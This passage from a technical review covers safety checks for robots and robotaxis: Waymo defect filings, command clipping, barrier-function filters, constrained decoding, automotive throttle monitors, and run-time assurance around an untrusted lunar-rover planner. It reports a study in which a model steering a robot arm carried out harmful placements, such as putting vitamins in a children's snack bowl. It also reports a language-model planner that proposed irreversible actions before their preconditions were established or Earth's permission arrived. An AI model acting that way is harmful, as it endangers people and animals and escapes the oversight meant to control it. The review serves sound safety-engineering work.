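Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both the flood filing and the June freeway filing. The filings don't show whether the fault was in a learned model, a hand-written rule, or the way the two worked together. Waymo also doesn't explain in the flood filing whether the onboard layer that monitors its trajectories checked the route into the water and accepted it, or had no test for water.

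Waymo also doesn't give the depth of the water, the distance at which the car detected it, the software's confidence, or the car's speed as it entered. With the distance, an outside engineer could at least work out whether a gentle stop had been possible.

The list of events may also be incomplete. Electrek (2026) reports a flood incident in San Antonio about two weeks before the one on 20 April, but the flood filing doesn't mention the earlier incident. The June filing refers to "these and other events" without describing the others.

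### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. Over 200 million driverless miles, that would be a large benefit, and two dozen wrong turns into closed lanes wouldn't justify dismissing it. But the figure is Waymo's own, and it doesn't measure the danger from these defects very well.

The crash record counts only crashes. None of the 13 entries into closed lanes behind the June recall caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo says the same of the 11 in the autumn. Those 24 entries therefore don't change the crash record, but they are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 24 entries.

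The record also covers only the conditions in which Waymo let its cars drive. When the company pauses service during a storm, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles, while many people still have to drive. Waymo says it compares its cars with statistically similar human driving. But if the human figures include storms during which Waymo had paused service, the comparison favours Waymo.

Human drivers also make mistakes largely independently, while Waymo's cars share software. If one Waymo drives between the cones, others that meet the same closure are likely to do the same, as seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. An average over millions of ordinary miles reveals little about the risk of such a cluster.

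## Checking motor commands: what limits and safety filters catch and miss

An ordinary speed limit would not have stopped the Cruise car or the Waymo car in San Antonio, yet robot software often relies on such limits. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) calls speed checking the most common safety mechanism in the code that connects VLAs to robots. Some of that code, such as OpenVLA's deployment script, sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking them against any range.

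### Clipping the commands of three policies

Gupta, an independent researcher, wrote SafeContract, a tool that processes a policy's commands before they reach the motors. It needs no access to the model. It sets a minimum and maximum position for each joint, and a speed limit, defined as the largest change allowed from one command to the next. SafeContract clips the position to the allowed range, reduces any change that exceeds the speed limit, clips the position again and logs every violation.

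Hand-picked limits can be badly wrong. Gupta found that a common speed limit of 0.05 per step would have clipped a significant fraction of an expert's motions, so SafeContract can learn its limits from demonstrations instead. It sets position limits with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for setting a monitor's threshold. In demonstrations kept back for testing, 97.9% of the position values fell within the learned limits. The speed limit for each joint is the 99th percentile of that joint's per-step changes in the demonstrations, so one in a hundred of the expert's changes exceeds it. On a robot with 14 joints, if the joints were independent, at least one would exceed its limit in about 13% of time steps, so a single violation is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

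The experiment used three policies in simulation. Diffusion Policy, which generates smooth motions from noise, and VQ-BeT, which picks motions from a learned set of discrete codes, each pushed a T-shaped block onto a target. ACT, which outputs chunks of continuous motion, controlled a two-armed robot with 14 joints that had to pass a cube from one hand to the other. Gupta ran 450 attempts without clipping and 450 with it.

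| | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without clipping | 116 of 200 (58%) | 113 of 200 (56.5%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Success with clipping | 114 of 200 (57%) | 109 of 200 (54.5%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Speed violations with clipping on | 772 | 1,847 | 4,758 |

All three policies did slightly worse with clipping. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Gupta concludes that clipping did no significant harm to performance, but the samples are too small to rule out a real loss. For the three policies together, success fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and the data are compatible with a true drop of about 8 percentage points. For ACT alone, they are compatible with a drop of as much as 25 points.

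Clipping the speed in thousands of commands didn't make the robots more successful either, which suggests that excessive speed didn't cause many of the failures.

### Why speed violations didn't predict failure

Gupta also measured how well various signals separated failed attempts from successful ones, using 100 attempts for each policy on the block task and 50 on the cube task. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

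| Signal, measured over a whole attempt | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Speed violations were nearly useless for detecting failures by ACT, which failed 19 of its 50 attempts without clipping. Gupta attributes these failures to wrong actions that "happen to look physically valid", much like the normal reaches to the wrong place in the LIBERO tests.

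With Diffusion Policy, attempts with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed. Gupta's explanation, that successful attempts contain larger, more confident motions, may be right, but an AUROC of 0.41 from 100 attempts could also be due to chance. Jerk has the same AUROC for this policy, and its 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.54 includes 0.5, the value expected from chance.

Direction reversals did better because a policy that keeps moving a joint back and forth is making little progress, even if the movement is slow. Jerk was informative mainly for VQ-BeT, which moves roughly because it jumps from one discrete code to another.

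These scores don't show that a monitor could have stopped the robot in time. Gupta calculated each signal over the whole attempt, and a robot that misses the block and then moves back and forth until time runs out has many reversals because it has already failed. Gupta also points out that the tests were all in simulation and didn't include OpenVLA or π0. The paper gives the limits on the block task as fixed numbers in one place but describes them as learned from demonstrations in another.

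A speed limit can prevent injuries even if it doesn't predict whether the task will succeed. In the collision model behind the contact limits for industrial robots, peak force is proportional to speed, so slowing a reach from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s halves the peak force on anyone in the way, whether or not the gripper is heading for the right cup. Task success doesn't measure safety, because a robot may drop every cup without ever hurting anybody, or complete every task by swinging its arm through a crowded room.

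A limit meant to protect people has to be based on what a human body can tolerate. A limit learned from demonstrations only reflects how fast the demonstrator moved. If that person worked at 1.0 m/s with nobody nearby, the learned limit will allow about the same speed next to a child.

### Which checks come first, and when to reject a command

SafetyGuard, a component of the robot software platform PhyAgentOS, checks every command just before it goes to the robot. According to Liu and colleagues, it checks the type and number of values, the limits on position, speed and acceleration, and how long and how often a command applies. A separate component converts units and coordinate frames before these checks.

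It makes sense to establish what a number means before testing its size. The table lists the checks in that order, with example faults and a suitable response to each.

| Check | Example of a fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of values | Six values for a seven-joint arm | Reject |
| Unit and frame | Degrees sent to a controller that uses radians | Convert if the unit is declared, otherwise reject |
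| Missing or infinite values | The result of a division by zero | Reject |
| Range | A target 1 cm outside the workspace | Clip if the intended motion stays the same |
| Rate of change | A sudden jump between two commands | Slow the change, or reject a large jump |
| Age | A motion planned before the camera froze | Reject |

PhyAgentOS adjusts a value into range only if doing so preserves the command's intended meaning. Malformed, incomplete or abruptly unsafe commands are rejected "rather than silently repaired", as Liu and colleagues put it.

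Silently replacing an out-of-range command with the nearest allowed value, known as clipping, can turn a small mistake into a large motion. Suppose a policy outputs a joint angle of 30 degrees, but the controller reads the 30 as radians. If the joint's limit is 2.9 radians, clipping sets the target to 2.9 radians, or 166 degrees, and the joint swings to the end of its range. Clipping an infinite speed likewise produces the highest permitted speed. The special value "not a number" can pass a range check. Computers treat any greater-than or less-than comparison with it as false, so a rule that rejects values greater than the limit won't reject it.

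Clipping can change the direction of even a sensible command. If a policy commands 10 cm forward and 2 cm to the left, and each direction has a limit of 5 cm, clipping produces 5 cm forward and 2 cm left. The gripper then moves 22 degrees left of forward instead of 11. Halving both numbers would keep the direction, though the gripper would still stop short of the commanded position.

Sudden jumps often occur when one chunk of motion replaces another. Software can blend the two, but Gao and colleagues warn that averaging different behaviours can produce an invalid motion, as it did at the kitchen island.

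An outdated command usually has a normal size, so software can detect the problem only from its timestamp. Storing longer motions in advance helps a robot keep going through a network delay, but Gao and colleagues note that it can also prolong outdated behaviour. PhyAgentOS therefore has its components send regular signals, called heartbeats. If a heartbeat stops, the software ends the session in a controlled way so that the robot doesn't continue on old information.

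SafetyGuard also logs each intervention with a code, so engineers can tell a blocked command from an ordinary task failure. The robot's own joint limits and emergency stop keep working if the software above them fails.

These checks are cheap and catch many errors of scale and unit, though not an invented value that happens to be in range.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed cap slows a robot even in empty space, yet may be too high right next to an obstacle. A control barrier function makes the permitted speed depend on the distance. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require

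$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly $h$ may shrink.

If $h$ is the distance $d$ to an obstacle and the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h$ is $-v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha d$$

With $\alpha$ at 2 per second, a robot may approach an obstacle at up to 0.4 m/s from 0.2 m away, and at up to 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m away. If it starts 0.2 m away and always moves as fast as the rule permits, it is still 2.7 cm from the obstacle after one second and 0.4 cm after two, and the distance never reaches zero.

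A safety filter enforces this condition while changing the policy's command as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose an obstacle is 0.2 m away, and the policy commands 0.6 m/s toward it and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed toward the obstacle to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

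The filter's calculation is only as accurate as the measured distance. If a sensor reports 0.6 m when the obstacle is 0.2 m away, the filter permits 1.2 m/s. If the reading stays 0.4 m too high, a robot moving at the permitted speed hits the obstacle after about 0.2 seconds, still travelling at 0.8 m/s, without ever exceeding the limit the filter calculated.

### Safety filters on VLAs

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind, AEGIS, to the VLA π0.5. A VLM looks at the scene and the instruction and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model finds that object in the image. Software then uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around the object, and $h$ is the distance between that ellipsoid and another around the gripper. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2% of the control cycle.

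The researchers tested AEGIS in 50 attempts at each of 32 simulated scenes, with an obstacle either close to the target or directly in the robot's path.

| | π0.5 | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper moves without turning | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task success, gripper moves without turning | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| No collision, gripper moves and turns | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, gripper moves and turns | 57.8% | 67.5% |

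Avoiding collisions often helped the robot complete its task, because a toppled obstacle can hide the object it needs. But on long tasks with the gripper free to turn, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The success rates also include attempts in which the robot hit something but still finished the task.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the vision-language model identifies the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Still, 22% to 31% of attempts had a collision. The researchers attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system identified the wrong object, misplaced it or underestimated its size. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things.

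The filter's setting left little room for such errors. With $\alpha$ at 10 per second, it would start to slow a gripper approaching at 0.2 m/s only 2 cm from the obstacle. If the cameras placed the obstacle 2 cm too far away, the gripper would hit it without slowing down.

Engineers can also apply the constraints while the policy is generating its motion, rather than correcting finished commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compared this approach with AEGIS. On the Object tasks, it avoided collisions in 84% of attempts on average, against 75% for AEGIS, but it was slower, averaging about 306 steps per attempt against 201. Hu and colleagues ended attempts after 300 steps, and some of the averages for this approach exceed that limit, so it apparently had more time to finish.

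Hu and colleagues also noticed that when the filter prevented a collision by pushing the arm away from an obstacle, the arm sometimes ended up higher than in nearly all the training data. The policy then behaved erratically because of this distribution shift.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. With a filter like AEGIS, the robot never hit the obstacle in 240 attempts across two models and three sets of training data. Without the filter, models trained on ordinary demonstrations hit it every time. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision, in 20 attempts each.

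| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge attempts and 45% of the drawer attempts, counting attempts with collisions. Adding the filter prevented collisions but cut both completion rates to 5%.

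More varied demonstrations fixed much of this. People gave the same number of demonstrations but guided the arm along curved paths or to the left and right of the usual path, so the policy had examples of how to continue from more positions. The robot did well even when those demonstrations contained no obstacles. The filter was still needed, because without it, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided familiar obstacles in 80% of sponge attempts and unfamiliar ones in only 50%.

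The lack of collisions in these tests is probably partly due to the simple setting, usually one obstacle on a table. The simulated scenes in which AEGIS often failed were more cluttered.

### Ruling out choices before the policy picks one

Some policies assign a probability to each action on a fixed list, such as moving forward or turning, and then choose one. Software can rule out unsafe actions before such a policy chooses. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues call this constrained decoding in *SafeDec* (2025). Programmers similarly make a language model produce valid computer code by blocking words that would break the grammar.

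For each possible action, SafeDec predicts the robot's next position with a simple model of its motion. It then tests the resulting path against a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that depend on time. One rule forbids certain areas, another forbids entering an area before visiting a different one, and a third forbids returning to an area after leaving it. A plain speed or range limit can't express the last two, because they depend on where the robot has been.

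In the hard version, any action that would break the rule gets a probability of zero. The soft version makes actions more likely the further they keep the robot from breaking the rule, but never excludes one entirely. Kapoor and colleagues compared both with a conventional filter, which lets the policy choose first and replaces an unsafe choice with a default such as turning on the spot. They ran three navigation policies in simulated homes, usually 200 times per combination of policy and rule. The averages over three policies and three rules are:

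| Method | Followed the rule | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Conventional filter | 100% | 71.3% |
| Hard constrained decoding | 100% | 73.9% |
| Soft constrained decoding | 91.6% | 78.4% |

Hard decoding did slightly better than the filter, probably because the policy's next-best action is often more useful than turning on the spot. The soft version completed more tasks but broke the rule roughly once every twelve runs, which might be acceptable for a rule about keeping off a carpet but not for one about a staircase.

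The 100% figure depends on knowing exactly where the robot and the forbidden areas are, and here the simulator provided those coordinates. When Kapoor and colleagues added errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree per step to the predicted motion, the robots followed the rules only slightly less often. A forbidden area missing from the map would be a much bigger problem. The method also needs access to the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to models like π0.7 that generate real-valued motions.

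Avoiding violations one step at a time can also leave the robot stuck. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot looking for an apple. The unmodified policy failed with a safety cost of 23, a score that rises with each violation. Soft constrained decoding reduced the cost to 3, but the robot ended the attempt early without reaching the apple. With the researchers' method, which also checks whether an action leaves a way to finish safely, the robot reached the apple at a cost of 11. The researchers selected this episode as an illustration, but across six simulated settings their method reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

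### Hazards that nobody listed

A filter can enforce only the constraints somebody has given it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper by Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps well clear of the pitcher, so a collision filter does not intervene, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

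Some developers acknowledge this limitation. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a safety layer designed "under the assumption of known explicit safety constraints".

One response is to have a model write constraints as they are needed. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to translate a person's instructions into constraints, a perception system to locate the objects involved, and a filter to enforce the constraints. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a written set of safety rules that can grow while the robot is in use. A separate model checks each plan and suggests constraints missing from the set, and a review step validates them.

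Letting a robot infer its own safety rules helps with hazards that no programmer listed, but the inferred rules may be wrong. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred its rules from camera images. The robot enforced its rules correctly, but it still failed when it misunderstood the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place. A filter with a misplaced boundary, like one with a faulty distance sensor, checks commands against wrong information.

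Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot should treat an unresolved danger as unknown instead of safe. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask someone before moving the lamp. This takes time, and a robot that stops to ask about every cord would soon annoy its owner. The delay is easier to justify when the possible damage is serious and a second look is quick.

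### When stopping does the damage

Many filters stop the machine as a fallback, but a sudden stop can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a Franka arm carrying water. A controller that ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds to stop the arm, and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

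If the arm starts at 0.5 m/s and slows steadily, it travels about 18 cm in the faster stop and 22 cm in the gentler one. If a person is 20 cm away, the faster stop is better with cold water. With boiling water, neither stop is good, and the robot should have started slowing earlier.

Tsai and colleagues therefore argue that a robot should make sure in advance that it has a safe way to stop, and update that plan when its load or surroundings change. Some filters already keep a backup motion ready and reject any command that would make that motion impossible. The monitor that predicts whether a walking humanoid could still stop works similarly. Both depend on a correct model of what the robot is carrying, since a plan made for an empty cup may fail with a full one.

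Stopping remains a reasonable default. A fixed arm with an empty gripper can usually just hold still, but a robot that carries hot liquid, supports a person or balances on two legs needs a fallback designed for that situation.

### Safe motions that carry out a harmful instruction

A robot can do something harmful slowly and smoothly, even with perfect limits on position and speed. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and told it to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, or vitamins in a children's snack bowl. The software around the model limited motions that were too fast or out of range. It also let the model give up, but only on goals that couldn't be achieved.

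GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four, three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate. The other attempts failed because the arm handled the objects badly. None of this would have triggered the limits, since moving a knife to a basket takes the same kind of motion as moving it to a cutting board.

The model's logs contain plenty of caution, but nearly all of it concerns the arm's own motion, such as lifting the gripper to avoid dragging the blade. Possible harm to a child or pet came up in only 3 of 464 calls to the model. In one of them, the model's reasoning included making sure no cats were around, but it never checked.

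Grover then tested a simple remedy. Before the first motion, the software shows the model the same camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. GPT-6 Astra declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on the cutting board.

With so few trials, the true rate of catching these instructions could be as low as 80%, and up to 20% of harmless ones could still trigger a refusal. Using recorded images, Grover asked the question only about the start of each task, so the result doesn't cover a child who reaches into the basket halfway through. All three dangers were also common knowledge and obvious from the wording. Because the same model answers the question and controls the arm, a danger it doesn't recognise would get past both the check and the control of the arm.

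## Independent checks and backups: a car throttle and a lunar robot

A check gives little protection if it fails together with the thing it checks. Car makers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors, a computer and a small motor. The cable had opened the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine, only as far as the driver's foot pulled it. In the new system, a computer fault could open the throttle while the driver was trying to brake.

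### One pedal reading through three levels

A working group of German car makers standardised the checks for these systems in a design called EGAS, short for electronic gas pedal. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, by the engineer nvdungx, summarises its three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary engine software, which reads the pedal and calculates how much torque the engine should produce. Level 2 looks for faults in that calculation by monitoring Level 1's inputs and outputs. Level 3 tests the processor by sending it questions with known answers, and can trigger a shutdown independently. The chip maker Texas Instruments describes Level 3 as an external monitoring element, so it doesn't rely on the processor it tests.

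The pedal needs its own check, because all three levels would otherwise work from the same wrong reading. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes how Toyota did this in the Camry. The pedal sends two voltages that rise at the same rate as the driver presses it, with the second 0.8 V higher than the first. The computer records a fault if the difference falls outside a range of about 0.4 to 1.2 V.

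If the voltages are 1.6 V and 2.4 V, the difference is 0.8 V and the computer accepts the reading. If a bad contact then makes the first signal jump to 3.0 V, the difference becomes −0.6 V and the check fails. It also fails if the two wires touch, because both then carry the same voltage and the difference is zero. If Toyota had used two identical signals, the computer could not have detected touching wires this way, because the voltages would normally match.

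Toyota's design differs from EGAS after this point. NASA found that Toyota's second processor exchanged data with the main one and could cut power to the throttle motor, but didn't repeat the main processor's calculation. In EGAS, Level 2 does its own calculation. For example, Level 1 might convert the pedal reading into 60 N·m of torque, while Level 2 uses a simpler formula to calculate that this pedal position could justify at most 80 N·m. If a corrupted number in Level 1 then drives the engine to 200 N·m, Level 2 detects the excess. *Method for controlling a vehicle drive unit* (Doerr, Hagman and colleagues, 2009) applies the same check to vehicles with several motors by adding up the actual torques and continuously comparing the total with the allowable total.

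Level 2 can be simple because it only has to detect a dangerous excess. An error of 15 N·m would go undetected in this example, but the driver would feel a slight pull and ease off the pedal. A damaged processor is a bigger problem because it could get both calculations wrong in the same way. Level 3 is designed to detect that.

According to nvdungx, the EGAS guidelines treat a defect as "assumed" until it has lasted for a set time, and allow an engine stop only when no other controllable response is left. *Electronic Throttle Control* (Mauser and Thurner, 1999) describes a similar graded response at Siemens, which made throttle controllers. With a minor fault, the car drives normally on its spare sensor. With a more serious one, it still follows the pedal, but with less torque and gentler acceleration. The next stage holds the engine slightly above idle, enough to keep the heating and power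 steering working, and the last stage stops the car.

Toyota also had a cruder protection, which cut fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 rpm whenever the sensors showed that the pedal was released. This worked no matter what had opened the throttle, but not if both sensors wrongly showed that the pedal was pressed.

### Requests from outside the throttle

Mauser and Thurner calculated how likely various designs were to cause a runaway, meaning unwanted high engine power. They divided the system into 40 parts with 72 ways of failing, and generated sequences of faults to see where each led. They compared a single processor, two processors that tested each other, the same pair with the torque calculation done twice, and a fully doubled system with separate signal converters.

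Far fewer than 1% of single faults led to a runaway in any design, and most double faults left the engine idling or stopped it. But only the two designs that combined mutual processor tests with a repeated calculation were safe enough to build. In the fully doubled system, the only kind of single fault that could still cause a runaway was a wrong torque request from another part of the car, such as the automatic gearbox. The throttle controller could not recognise such a request as wrong. Mauser and Thurner concluded that these requests, which the designers had regarded as comfort functions, were critical to safety.

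A learned driving model would send torque requests to the engine computer, as the gearbox does. If it requested 200 N·m because it had misclassified a flooded road as dry, a perfect throttle controller would deliver 200 N·m. Under EGAS, the sender is responsible for the content of its requests, and the engine computer checks only that they arrive intact and up to date. This division of responsibility works for a gearbox, whose maker can specify exactly which requests are correct, but it is much harder to apply to a model that steers by camera.

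Limiting what each sender can command helps somewhat. In the 2005 Camry, only the pedal could open the throttle fully. The cruise control could accelerate the car at no more than 0.06 g, or about 0.6 m/s², which adds roughly 1.3 mph each second. A driver has time to respond to an error of that size, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Level 2 can check Level 1 because a short calculation gives the right torque for a pedal position. No short calculation gives the right path through a busy warehouse, so engineers train a model to find one. The Simplex design, an early form of what engineers now call run-time assurance, avoids this problem by pairing an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple one that engineers trust. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still bring the machine to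 safety, which is easier to check than whether a path is right.

The hard part is switching early enough. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, gives the calculation for a warehouse robot whose backup is to brake:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a reserve. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a reserve of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.

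The switch has to come before that because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s can travel another 12 cm before the next check, so braking should begin once the clearance falls below 1.07 m. In Or's example, a pallet blocks part of the view, and the robot can detect only 0.8 m of clearance. If it were already moving at 1.2 m/s, it would stop with 5 cm to spare. If it had slowed to 0.9 m/s before reaching the pallet, it would have needed 0.77 m, including the reserve and the distance covered before the next check, and could have continued.

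This rule works regardless of why the model chose its speed, as a speed limit does, but it depends on the measured clearance, as a safety filter does. An out-of-date map can therefore defeat it. In a case Or describes, the instruction is harmless, but the model proposes a shortcut through an aisle that the map shows as free, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map. Or calls this a silent failure, since nothing crashes and no alarm sounds. The remedy is to subtract the possible error from the clearance before applying the rule, and to assume a large error for old or blocked readings. A measured 1.2 m that might be 0.3 m too high then counts as 0.9 m, and the robot brakes.

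The backup must also work where it takes over. A Waymo in Atlanta got stuck when its fallback took it into a flooded car park, and a humanoid robot can't simply halt mid-step. In such cases, the rule for switching to the backup needs a model of the backup's limits as well as the distance to the obstacle.

### A robot that may guess, except when it can't undo the result

Braking cannot stop a mistake that is complete the moment it happens. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an unstaffed base near the Moon's south pole. The Tsinghua University researchers treat the rover's planner, a language model called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as untrusted.

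In one mission, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it is broken too. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes 308.5 seconds, nearly all of which a controller spends reviewing the request. Earth will soon drop below the horizon, so a planner might pull the module before getting permission.

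The researchers' method, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), keeps a list of facts and marks each one true, false or undecided. A few facts that surveyors established in advance start as true. After that, only measurements can change the list. The inventory can't, and neither can anything the planner writes. AKR then applies a different rule to each type of action:

- The rover may start a reversible action unless the list shows that one of its preconditions is false.
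- It may start an irreversible action only if the list shows that all its preconditions are true.

So the rover can drive to a shelf based on an inventory entry that may be wrong. If the shelf is empty, it loses some time. If the plan includes an object that doesn't exist, as in the household planning tests, the rover would try to grasp it and fail. Once a guess fails, the rover has to check that fact by measurement before relying on it again.

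When the planner proposes an irreversible action, the software withholds it if it hasn't yet established whether a precondition holds. It then finds the least demanding set of measurements that would establish this before the deadline. Reading a serial plate, for example, takes 5.7 seconds and also shows whether a shelf is occupied. If no set of measurements can establish it in time, the rover stops and reports which action was withheld.

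Huang and colleagues prove that under this rule no irreversible action starts on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. They show that the list stays correct over time. It is correct at the start, a conclusive measurement records the correct value, an inconclusive one records "undecided", and facts that an action doesn't affect stay as they were. Any precondition marked true when the rover checks the list is therefore true.

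Those steps depend on the facts established in advance and every definite measurement being right, and on each action changing only what its description lists. Some things, such as a circuit breaker, can change by themselves, so the rover reads them immediately before every action. This works only if nothing changes between the reading and the start of the action. Engineers can test much of this before launch, but they can't test every plan that a language model might write.

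The proof also covers only the preconditions someone wrote down. If nobody listed "the cable is clear of the module", the rover will pull the module even when the cable is in the way, much as a collision filter misses a lamp cord.

### What the rule prevented and what it cost

Huang and colleagues tested AKR in a physics simulation of the rover and in many more simplified random trials. They compared it with an optimistic rule, which permits any action unless a precondition is known to be false, and a cautious rule, which requires proof before every action. The times and successes come from 27 simulated rover runs per rule, and the last row comes from random trials with correct measurements.

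| | Optimistic rule | Cautious rule | AKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 24 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Median mission time | 801 s | 1,098 s | 991 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 21 | 32 | 24 |
| Trials with an irreversible action on a false precondition | about 7% | 0 | 0 |

AKR had no such action in 21,000 random trials. In some trials every inventory entry was false, and in others a fault was added to every plan that contained an irreversible action. The cautious rule did equally well, so the protection comes entirely from treating irreversible actions strictly, and being strict about other actions mostly wastes time.

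Across all 58 rover runs with AKR, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times in normal operation, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The software withheld all 23. Under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight did damage or lost cargo. Six times, the rover put a container on a stand that was already full, and the container ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

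False beliefs caused few of these errors. Huang and colleagues replayed 2,033 random trials in which the optimistic rule had led to a hazardous action. The rover had never checked the precondition in 1,405 trials, a measurement had been inconclusive in 616, and an inventory entry had been false in only 12. A check for contradictions between the plan and known facts would have missed nearly all of these errors, because the plan contradicted no known fact.

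The delay was sometimes large. In one delivery with mixed-up records, the median time was 1,177 seconds under AKR and 412 under the optimistic rule. The necessary reading took under six seconds, but the planner had already picked up the cargo, so the rover had to put it down to read the plate. These times also exclude the planner's computing time, a median of 744 seconds per run, because the researchers paused the mission clock during each call. On a real mission, that computing time could easily use up the time left for asking Earth, though it wouldn't make a premature removal any more likely.

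Using an untrusted planner helps with faults that engineers didn't foresee. On seven missions with such faults, AKR completed 20 of 21 runs, while conventional space software, which follows prewritten procedures, completed none of the missions. After engineers diagnosed six of the faults and revised the procedures, one conventional system handled four of the six and another handled all six. The conventional software was more than twice as fast on ordinary deliveries.

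Five AKR runs ended because the rover had dropped something on the ground. The researchers classify picking up and putting down as reversible, because the rover can normally reverse them, but it dropped items in 10 of 196 such actions and had no way to retrieve them. The theorem still held, since no action on their list of irreversible actions had started wrongly. But an action that is reversible when it succeeds may not be when it fails, and the list doesn't account for this.

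### When the measurement is wrong

If a sensor reports an occupied stand as free, that error goes onto the list as a fact, and the rover puts the cargo down on top of whatever is there. The theorem doesn't protect against this. To test how such errors affect safety, Huang and colleagues flipped a share of the measured values at random. They found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates between 0.1% and 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%.

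Hazardous actions were much rarer than wrong measurements because most measurements don't decide whether an irreversible action may start. In the rover simulation, 40 of 5,537 measured values (0.7%) were wrong, which is well within the range of error rates that led to no hazardous actions. Serial-plate readings were wrong 0.6% of the time, but camera readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong in 3 of 64 cases (4.7%).

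A more serious limitation is that the random trials flipped each value independently. At the lunar pole, the sun is always low, and a long shadow could make the same full stand look empty every time the rover looked, so a second reading would confirm the error. The rover simulation kept the sun at a fixed 12 degrees above the horizon, and Huang and colleagues list lower sunlight and related errors in several views as their next tests.

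### Two channels with one cause

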